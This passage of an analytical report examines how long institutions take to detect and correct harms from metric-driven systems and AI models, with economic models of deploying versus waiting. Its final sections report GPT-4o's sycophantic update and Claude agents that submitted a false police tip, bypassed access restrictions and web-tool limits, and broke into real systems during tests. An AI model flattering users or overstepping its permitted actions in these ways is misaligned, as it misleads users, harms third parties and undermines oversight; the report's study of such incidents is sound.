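| Facebook's 2018 ranking | 2018 | Before 2021, internally | Not dated | Not dated | Not measured | Unknown |
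| Meta's recommendations of minors' accounts | Before June 2019 | June 2019, internally | June 2019 to August 2026 | Ordered in August 2026 | Not measured | Unknown |

Two of the four margins are clearly negative, and none is clearly positive. In schools, hospitals and lending, the correction came too late for at least some people. For recommenders, nobody has measured how much of the harm is reversible. The clearest example of a positive margin is outside the four cases. In 2020, Britain's exam regulator withdrew its adjusted grades after four days.

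### Waiting for a warning and waiting for recognition

| Episode | Deployment to first warning | First warning to recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | About 4 years | 1 to 2 years |
| Atlanta | Up to 9 years | At least 1½ years |
| No Child Left Behind | None, because the warning came first | About 9 years from deployment |
| Stafford | 5 to 6 years | 1 to 2 years |
| VA | None, because the warning came first | Up to 3½ years or so from deployment |
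| Mortgage models | About 11 years | None on record |
| Equifax | Up to 3 weeks | Days at most |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking | Less than 3 years | No recognition on record |
| Minors' accounts | Unknown | Up to 7 years |

The wait for a warning was longer than the wait for recognition in lending, but seems to have been shorter with recommenders. In the school and hospital cases, Kentucky, Atlanta and Stafford went years without a credible warning, while Congress and the VA adopted their targets after the warning had arrived.

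The two delays need different remedies. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, includes many examples of both. *Twelve late lessons*, by the book's editors, distinguishes "institutional ignorance", where somebody has the relevant information but the decision-makers don't, from "societal ignorance", where nobody has it. Better communication can cure institutional ignorance, while societal ignorance requires research and technologies flexible enough to cope with surprises. By this distinction, Phoenix's veterans needed someone to read the reports, while an earlier count of erasures would have helped Atlanta's pupils.

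Some of the pattern probably reflects which organizations' internal records outsiders have seen. Inspectors searched the VA's records and a court published Meta's, and both sets contained early warnings. For mortgage lending, the earliest warning in the table is a regulator's public guidance, but lenders may have had earlier internal warnings that were never made public.

### What goes with a negative margin

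Every case except lending had an audit measure, but nobody was obliged to respond to it, so a missing measure is a poor explanation for the delays. American schools had the national test, NAEP, throughout. The gap that Reardon and colleagues measured had already appeared in studies of the 1990s, so NAEP had been producing similar results for some thirty years. English hospitals had a patient survey, the VA had an inspector general, and Meta's own staff took measurements. Lending lacked an audit measure for a central harm, the refusal of people who would have repaid.

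Outcomes can be slow in schools and lending, where a pupil's lost learning or a borrower's default may take years to appear. At Stafford, however, staff and relatives could see the poor care at once. The evidence on recommenders is mixed. The experiment on X detected changed opinions within seven weeks, but any effect on teenagers' mental health could take much longer to appear. Slow outcomes plausibly delay warnings, but a margin can be negative without them.

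In all four cases, the people or companies being judged held much of the data. Teachers handled answer sheets, hospital staff recorded waits, the companies that report debts ruled on disputes about them, and Meta kept its research to itself. Because this is true of all four, comparing them cannot show how it affects detection. The Equifax fault provides a little evidence, since the company found the error in about three weeks but the public did not learn of it until August. Holding the data may help the holder detect a problem sooner while delaying detection by everyone else.

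Universal rollout has the same problem, since large institutions introduce most targets and rankings everywhere. Suppose a factor has no connection with the margin but is present in 80 percent of metric-driven systems. It will appear in all four cases 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). If we test five such factors, each independent of the others, at least one will appear in all four cases 93 percent of the time (1 − (1 − 0.41)⁵). Finding a factor in all four cases is therefore almost no evidence that it is a cause. Universal rollout also helped expose the problem with Britain's exam grades, so it hides only the harms that people need a comparison group to detect.

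Persistence fits best, but partly by definition, since a harm that outlasts its cause and resists repair has a short window. In the VA case, whether the margin was positive or negative depended on the veteran's condition, because the same false records harmed both veterans who could safely be seen a few months late and veterans whose illness was getting worse. Persistence also has a practical advantage over the other four candidates, because people can often judge it before deployment. The European Environment Agency's editors point out that nobody foresaw the ozone hole, yet enough was known from the start about how long CFCs last in the environment to serve as a warning. Likewise, a school district doesn't have to predict cheating to know that a child goes through third grade only once.

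### Cases chosen because they went wrong

*Late lessons* seems to support the comparison. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, and the government decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later. In many of the 14 histories, as with the VA's waiting lists, adequate information existed well before regulators acted, but either it did not reach the right people early enough or they discounted it.

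But the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the agency chose its histories in much the same way. All 14 concern well-known hazards that authorities once regarded as harmless. Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described, and the scientist who discovered the ozone hole wrote the chapter on ozone-destroying chemicals. The editors disclosed both facts. They also asked industry representatives for cases where precaution had proved unnecessary, and reported that no suitable examples emerged.

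Hansen and Tickner tried to fill that gap in a second volume in 2013. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* covers 88 cases that critics had called overregulation and confirms only four as false positives: the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign, warning labels on saccharin, reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a response to a corn disease. A case counted only if officials had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner judged about a third of the 88 to be real risks and the evidence on another third to be still unsettled. They concluded that false positives are "few and far between".

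Their numbers justify much less certainty than that. The 62 cases comprise roughly 29 real risks, 29 unsettled ones and four false alarms. The share of false alarms could therefore be anywhere from 6 percent, if every unsettled risk proves real, to 53 percent, if every one proves harmless. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticized the original version of the study for classing risks as real on weak grounds, such as treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. If Cox is right, the share of false alarms could be higher still.

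Neither figure measures how often warnings are wrong, because the study excluded alarms on which no regulator acted. One excluded alarm was the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. The excluded alarms are the most important ones for detection lag, because an official deciding whether to believe a warning needs to know how many similar warnings proved false.

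The Stafford episode also has uncounted warnings. Stafford's death ratio was the fourth highest in the country, so anyone who treated that ratio as proof of bad care would have had to say the same of the three trusts with higher ratios. To judge fairly how slowly officials reacted to Stafford, we would need to know what inspectors found, or would have found, at those three.

Acting on a false warning can also do irreversible harm. The American government vaccinated 40 million people against swine flu in 1976 after an outbreak at one army base. The epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths.

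### How much hindsight distorts

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes an experiment in which students read short accounts of little-known events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Some students were also told that one outcome had happened, which for most of them was false. On average, they judged that outcome 10.8 percentage points more probable than students who were told no outcome. The reported outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students who believed Britain had won considered the British officers' habit of learning caution only after defeats highly relevant, while those who believed the Gurkas had won considered it much less relevant.

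Fischhoff calculated that learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people assigned to it. A warning that deserved a 10 percent chance of being right when made would then seem to have had about an 18 percent chance. The largest effect in the experiment, a factor of 3.5, would raise that to 28 percent. The larger figure may suit disasters better, because unlikely outcomes shifted people's judgments most. Even an effect of that size would make a doubtful warning look only more credible, not conclusive.

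Later research also suggests a modest effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the 1975 work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, although their memories of their own predictions shifted toward what had happened.

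The dates in the table that come from documents don't depend on anyone's memory. The choice of document is more vulnerable to hindsight, because whoever picks the first credible warning from many old papers already knows how the case ended. A stricter method would give readers all the complaints and reports an organization received in a given year, without telling them what happened next, and ask which ones justified action. Until someone runs that test, the first-warning dates are probably somewhat too early, and the waits for recognition correspondingly too long.

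### Targets that did more good than harm

The table shows when particular harms occurred, not whether each system was good or bad overall. England's four-hour target apparently saved lives, and automated underwriting approved more borrowers while predicting defaults better. American schools are harder to judge. Reardon says in *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* (2026) that the average fourth grader in 2013 had the math skills of the average sixth grader in 1990. Scores have since fallen, and the New York Times' *Why U.S. Test Scores Are in a 'Generation-Long Decline'* (2026) reports that some experts partly blame the end of No Child Left Behind. The law cannot explain the whole rise, which began 12 years before it, but it may have improved learning while inflating state scores.

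A negative margin shows that, for one kind of harm, the institution could not rely on later correction and had to either prevent the harm or accept it. It therefore isn't enough to show that the institution should have rejected the target.

### What a fair sample would need

A fair sample would start from a list drawn up without regard to outcomes, such as every performance target that one health ministry introduced in a decade. Researchers would follow each target for a fixed number of years and log every warning when it arrived, including mistaken ones. If nobody had recognized a harm by the end, they would record that lag as unfinished and keep it in the analysis. Downing, Shah and colleagues came close to this by following all 222 drug approvals from one decade.

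To estimate the share of harmful systems that have a negative margin to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need up to 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² = 96 harmful systems. About a third of those 222 drugs developed a new safety problem. If a similar share of AI systems proved harmful, researchers would have to follow about 300 systems to find 96 harmful ones.

Without such a sample, nobody can say how long a typical detection lag is, how often the margin is negative, or which of the five factors matters most. But one well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. In Atlanta, most of the affected pupils were out of reach before help started, even though the cheating had stopped years earlier. The way cases were chosen also does not undermine comparisons within a case, such as the random assignment on X or the gap between state tests and NAEP. Those results may not hold elsewhere,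 but they can refute a general rule. NAEP existed for the whole life of No Child Left Behind, so anyone who proposes an audit measure as a sufficient safeguard has to explain who will be required to act on it.

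## Whether to deploy and learn or to wait

An institution that has not deployed a system has no harm to undo, but it goes without the benefits and may learn nothing while it waits. Economists have studied this trade-off for half a century. Their disagreement about AI is largely about whether a harm can become visible before many people use the system.

### The option value of waiting

The formal case for waiting comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the development of wilderness, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Both argue that delay can be justified even when a project looks worthwhile on average, if the future harm is uncertain, information about it will arrive, and nobody can fully undo the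 decision.

Suppose a road through a forest would bring a benefit of 10 in this decade and 10 in the next. There is a 30 percent chance that the forest will prove precious in the second decade, in which case losing it would do a harm of 50. Building now is worth 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 = 5 on average, which is better than never building. Waiting is better still if planners will know the forest's value before the second decade begins, because they can then build only if it proves ordinary, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The table shows what happens when one premise fails.

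| Situation | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| All three premises hold | 5 | 7 |
| The cost is certain to be 15 | 5 | 0 |
| No information will arrive | 5 | 0 |
| Planners can restore the forest at no cost | 17 | 7 |

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example it is 7, because a planner who waited without learning anything would not build later and would gain nothing. The OECD notes that policy costs can also be irreversible, so the same reasoning can favour delaying an expensive safeguard. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

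In the example, planners learn the forest's value whether or not they build the road. That assumption is reasonable for a forest, but whether it also holds for AI is the main point of dispute.

### When time alone brings information

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that time alone is enough to learn about a new technology's risks. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the model calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damages in those sectors grow with the technology's capabilities.

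A sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back later. That loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times all the later damage and lost output. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the technology initially has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and if it is, a disaster takes 20 years on average to occur. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years it falls to about 3 percent.

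In the example, half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and damages are one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6 percent and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster progress delays full adoption because it increases the possible damage, while a short delay gives up little compared with the very large benefits still to come.

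These waits are long partly because the new technology in the model starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that no sector should switch for about the first 18 years in the slower-growth case, or the first nine in the faster one. The argument for gradual adoption applies more broadly, but the 40-year figure is not a forecast for AI systems that are already more productive than what they replace.

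The more important assumption is that society learns equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave the case where society learns by using the technology to future work.

### When only use brings information

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his two-period model, a planner chooses the share of people, x, who adopt AI in the first period. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if the AI is harmful, damage d. The planner's prior probability that the AI is harmful is μ. If it is harmful, the harm becomes visible during the first period with probability x, which rises from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption. The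 planner discounts the second period by a factor δ.

If the planner can reverse adoption, and adopts fully in the second period unless harm has appeared, the expected value is

V(x) = x(b − μd) + δ[(1 − μx)b − μ(1 − x)d].

The first term is the expected net benefit in the first period. In the second period, the planner receives the benefit unless harm has appeared, which happens with probability μx. The damage occurs if the AI is harmful but nobody has noticed yet, which happens with probability μ(1 − x).

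With a benefit of 1, damage of 3, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 30 percent prior, the planner's value is V(x) = 0.09 + 0.64x. The value rises with every additional user, so the planner should let everyone adopt at once. Full adoption is worth 0.73, compared with 0.09 for waiting.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner who discovers harm cannot withdraw the AI from the share x who already use it. This happens with probability μx and costs d − b for each of those users, so the formula loses a further δμx²(d − b):

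V(x) = 0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x².

The value peaks where 0.64 = 1.08x, so the best share is 0.59. Adoption by 59 percent of people is worth 0.28, and adoption by everyone is worth 0.19. The planner stops short of full adoption because additional users make discovery more likely but also increase the number of people who cannot go back. (Gans's draft of January 2024 prints a formula that gives 77 percent, but it does not follow from the draft's own objective function.)

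Learning from use can also justify a rollout that looks harmful on average. Without any learning, the planner should adopt only if the prior is below one-third, the ratio of benefit to damage. If adoption is reversible and fully reveals harm, it is worthwhile as long as

1 − 3μ + 0.9(1 − μ) > 0,

which means a prior below 49 percent. A planner whose prior is 40 percent expects to lose in the first period but accepts the loss to find out whether the AI is safe. If adoption is irreversible, the limit is only about 37 percent, and even then the planner should start with part of the population.

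The published version, Gans (2025), *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reaches the same general conclusion, that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, says that "the case for a pause is a case for learning" about harms during the pause.

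### When use reveals harm slowly

Gans assumes that one period of full use always reveals a harm. This is optimistic, because test scores, hospital waits and credit scores were used nationwide for years before anyone in charge recognized the harm. The table extends his model to slower detection, using the same benefit, damage and discount factor. The last column assumes a 30 percent prior. Of these results, Gans reports only the general pattern for laboratory tests.

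| What can reveal the harm | Chance that it does so in the first period | Highest prior for an immediate, reversible rollout | Best first-period share if adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 100% with full use | 49% | 59% |
| Use | 50% with full use | 40% | 69% |
| Use | 25% with full use | 36% | 87% |
| Laboratory tests | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 100% |

With a 25 percent chance of detection, a reversible rollout is worthwhile only if 1.9 − 5.25μ is positive, so the prior μ must be below about 36 percent. If the chance of detection is 25 percent in every period, the median wait for detection is 2.4 periods, or nearly five years if each period lasts two years. That is slightly longer than the median of 4.2 years that Downing, Shah and colleagues found between a drug's approval and its first new safety action.

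In the last column, the best share rises as detection gets worse. With a 30 percent prior, the AI looks beneficial on average, so the only reason to hold back is the prospect of useful news, and that reason weakens when little news is coming. Although the best share is larger, the rollout is worth less, with its value falling from 0.28 to 0.19. Slow detection is therefore not always a reason for more caution. It moves both optimists and pessimists back toward what they would have done without any learning, so the decision depends more on an initial estimate that nobody can check.

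The source of the information matters even more than its speed. If adoption is irreversible and the chance of detecting harm is 25 percent in both cases, 87 percent of people should adopt at once when only use can reveal the harm, but nobody should when laboratory tests can reveal it.

Gans's reversible case also assumes that the damage stops as soon as people stop using the AI. If half of the damage continued through the second period, a full rollout would be worthwhile only up to a prior of 36 percent, even if use always revealed the harm. A smaller rollout could still make sense above that limit. Being able to switch a system off is therefore not enough to justify deploying it to learn.

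### Whether a small trial is enough

In Gans's model, a release to 1 percent of people has a 1 percent chance of revealing a harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first users provide much more information than later ones. In their model, the chance of learning something from a test on m people is (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of people needed for certainty and α is less than 1.

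If a test must cover 1 percent of the population to be certain of providing information, and α is 0.5, a test on 0.25 percent has a 50 percent chance of doing so. If it must cover the whole population, the same 0.25 percent test has only a 5 percent chance. Where small tests are informative and deployment is reversible, a regulator can require a small test of a risky system before deciding whether to allow a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of such a test.

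Which assumption is better depends on the harm. If a system injures one user in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 users has a 95 percent chance of including at least one injury, although someone still has to link the injury to the system. Other harms appear only when many people use a system and change their behaviour in response. Gans gives the example of schools, where generative AI could make assessment harder and so demotivate students, but over a longer period could also give them new, personalized ways to learn. Researchers can measure the direct effect on a student in a laboratory, but not how teachers, students and employers will adapt once everyone has the tool.

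This supports Gans's position for many of the harms in the historical cases. A trial in a few hospitals would not have shown how managers act when a whole country publishes its ratings. But releasing a system to everyone leaves no comparison group, and the X experiment suggests that a carefully designed small test can reveal some social effects that years of wide use did not.

Gans's policy advice is more cautious than his model's result for the reversible case. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he accepts that AI will probably have consequences that are hard to reverse, and recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyzes a similar choice for a single company. A company that runs a pilot learns how the technology works in its own organization, which it would not learn by waiting, and can still delay the larger commitment.

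### Use makes withdrawal harder

Both models set the chance of reversal in advance, but deployment can reduce it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even once it is clear that they harm learning. Gans notes that research tends to concentrate on a few designs. By the time a harm appears, the alternatives may be too far behind to replace the dominant design, so he favours public funding for neglected designs.

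A small change to Gans's model shows why this matters. With the same numbers and a 30 percent prior, full adoption is still best if there is a fixed 50 percent chance that the planner cannot reverse it, because a smaller release would not improve the odds of reversal. If that chance instead equals the share of people who have adopted, x, the value becomes 0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x³, and the best share falls to 63 percent. A planner who estimates reversibility from a small pilot and assumes it will stay the same after a national rollout will deploy too widely.

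### The costs of waiting

People can also suffer irreversible losses while an institution waits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this argument about AI far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such an AI could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. He assumes that people alive now have an average of 40 years left, which a successful launch would extend to 1,400. If a launch had a probability p of killing everyone, it would still increase average life expectancy as long as 1,400(1 − p) > 40, which means p must be below about 97 percent.

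That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If the risk falls over time, delay may be better. A remaining life expectancy of forty years implies that about 2.5 percent of people die each year, so waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than 2.5 percent in relative terms. Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year. A drop from 40 to 36 percent raises the chance of safety from 60 to 64 percent, a relative gain of 6.7 percent, so waiting is better. A drop from 10 to 9 percent gives a relative gain of only 1.1 percent, so launching is better. Bostrom's own results follow this pattern, and the delays are usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

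The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today, so he gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic called the paper close to irrelevant for policy because it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the analysis examines one part of a more complex moral view. The daily deaths also count against delay only if the AI would prevent them. Delaying a benefits algorithm or a feed forgoes only the improvement that system would have brought, which is often a much smaller loss.

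Rivals may also refuse to wait. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country's closest rival would catch up in about a year if the leader's frontier AI development stopped. He treats that year as the longest delay a regulator can accept. In his scenario, a lab that devoted all its computing power to safety research could halve the risk from a given model every 2.9 months.

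A year at that rate would cut the risk by a factor of about 18. If safety research were half as productive, the same year would cut it by a factor of about four. Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Unlike Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, however, his analysis allows waiting to reduce a danger, not only reveal it, if people use the time for safety work. Existing models remain in use during a pause, so their risks continue.

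### Resilience and speed limits

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case against waiting in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent dangers before they do damage, with resilience, the capacity to recover from them once they appear. He thought anticipation worked well against predictable dangers. Against unknown ones, he argued, a society that tries to prevent every imaginable harm wastes money on many that will never happen, and would do better to build up wealth, knowledge and other general resources that help with whatever does go wrong. He also argued that a society that forbids any trial without proof of safety loses the discoveries that would have made it safer.

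Like Collingridge, Wildavsky favoured learning from errors that people can correct. This works best when errors are small and quickly noticed, as with the British exam grades in 2020. General resources do little for people an institution can no longer reach, such as the Atlanta pupils who had left before help began. Resilience to harms like these also requires some anticipation, because the institution must prepare for them, for example by keeping records of who was affected.

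In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by use with learning by waiting. In their model, a company may know more than the regulator about a technology's dangers, but it cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success. They prove that the regulator can guarantee the best worst-case result with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as evidence arrives. A company is free to go more slowly. If a company that is more willing than the public to take risks holds back, its caution also benefits the public.

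Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), supports a similar cap that moves as the regulator becomes more or less optimistic. Neither result shows how high the cap should be. The newer model also allows for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, so deploying the technology faster or more widely would not reveal them sooner.

Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. But three years without recognized harm is only weak evidence of safety if harm is slow to be recognized. Someone who began with a 30 percent prior that these systems cause significant harm should lower it to about 20 percent if half of such harms come to light within four years, but only to about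 26 percent if it takes ten years for half to come to light.

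## What happened when AI models were corrected or withdrawn

AI companies have corrected or withdrawn several models since 2025. They can change a chatbot for everyone at once and usually hold records of what it wrote, which gives them advantages that schools and hospitals lack. For the problems where some dates are known, companies took from three days to at least two years to recognize the fault.

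### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the model supported delusions.

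OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which rate answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

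The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But the trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just begun to reward in training. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but the company launched it because users in the trial liked it.

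OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April it had accepted that something was wrong. That night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The detection lag was three days, and the full correction took about two more. As with the VA's waiting-time target, the first warning came before deployment.

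This fault was easy to see because users could compare the new answers with those from the week before, and one screenshot was enough to show the problem. OpenAI also still had the previous version, so it could roll back quickly.

The rollback restored the old model for future conversations, but it didn't change what people had already done on the updated model's advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week. If one in 100,000 of them had made a harmful decision because of the update, that would be 5,000 people. Nobody can calculate what share of the harm the rollback undid without knowing the actual number.

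OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over behaviour such as sycophancy even when the metrics are good. Testers' doubts could then stop an update before anyone has to roll it back, but only if managers are willing to hold back an update that did well in a user trial.

### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Some users complained that they had built their work around the old model, and others grieved for it as they would for a friend or partner. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and the company did so within days. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake and said people seemed more attached to particular AI models than they had been to earlier technologies.

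OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after first removing it. This time it gave two weeks' notice and reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure may understate how many people wanted the model, because only subscribers could choose it. If the figure is a share of all of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, it represents about 800,000 people.

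Users' attachment probably delayed the withdrawal but did not prevent it. The episode is only indirect evidence about safety corrections, since OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August to simplify its product, not because it had decided that the model was harmful. A company facing a clear danger might have kept the model withdrawn despite users' objections. Still, the sycophantic update in April was only days old when OpenAI withdrew it, whereas people had been using GPT-4o for 15 months by August. This contrast suggests that, with a chatbot, some of what Collingridge called entrenchment may come from users' feelings, which can form even if nobody has built anything that depends on the model.

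Meanwhile, the reasons to withdraw GPT-4o were becoming more serious. In late August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. Raine died on 11 April, about two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the model he last used was probably similar to the one the rollback restored. If the allegation is right, OpenAI fixed a sudden fault within days by restoring a version that had a slower, less visible fault.

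### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

The next episode involved three separate bugs in the infrastructure Anthropic uses to run its Claude models on several kinds of hardware. The bugs made some answers worse, though the model itself had not changed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often.

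*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's dates for two bugs. The first affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and became more serious from 29 August. The second affected Sonnet 4 and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, from 26 August to 5 September. Users began to complain in August, but Anthropic did not start a full investigation until late that month. By 12 September it had deployed mitigations for all three causes, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The detection lag for the first bug was nearly four weeks, and the response took another one to two weeks.

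InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that users' complaints about Claude looked like normal variation at first. In its postmortem of 17 September, Anthropic explained that its evaluations had missed the problems users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading problem conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to how the system shared traffic among servers.

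Simple arithmetic shows why a small fault can escape an evaluation. The first bug initially affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Suppose Claude normally answers 80 percent of test questions correctly, and the bug turns half of the affected answers from right to wrong. The expected score falls by 0.4 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by

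√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.3 percentage points.

Anthropic would have needed more than 38,000 questions for a drop of 0.4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, even if it knew the normal score exactly. It would also have had to send them through the live system, because a test on correctly configured servers would not have revealed the problem.

Some users had a much worse experience than the average suggested. Once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it tended to send follow-up requests there too. Those users had good reason to complain, even though the fault hardly changed the overall score. Searching for groups of users with unusually poor results might have revealed the fault sooner than a larger test of the average.

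Repairing the servers restored the quality of later answers, and a user who had noticed a bad answer could ask again. But anyone who had unknowingly put faulty code into their own software still had to find it. Among other improvements, Anthropic planned to run quality tests continuously on the live system.

### Claude's actions on real websites

AI agents, which use websites and other software to carry out tasks, can do harm that no user sees. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of such behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to access data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool.

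The best-documented case began on 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, falsely stating that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

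Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The company notified them on 7 October, nine days later. The police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had received the tip, but it had been marked as spam in their records and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. If it had reached a detective, 81 days could have passed before anyone explained that it was false. The spam marking, which Anthropic did not control, limited the harm.

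Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgment because Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency involved and began to change its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents similar incidents in those tests, but may make them less like the conditions in which customers use the model.

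An earlier incident went unrecognized for longer, even though Anthropic was searching for incidents of that kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests where it thought this could have happened, and found three break-ins. The search left out some transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. Staff came across those in August while gathering material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

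The record had existed for about seven months, but Anthropic had chosen where to search based on a mistaken belief about which tests were online. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, which is some evidence that the method works. However, a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share their blind spots.

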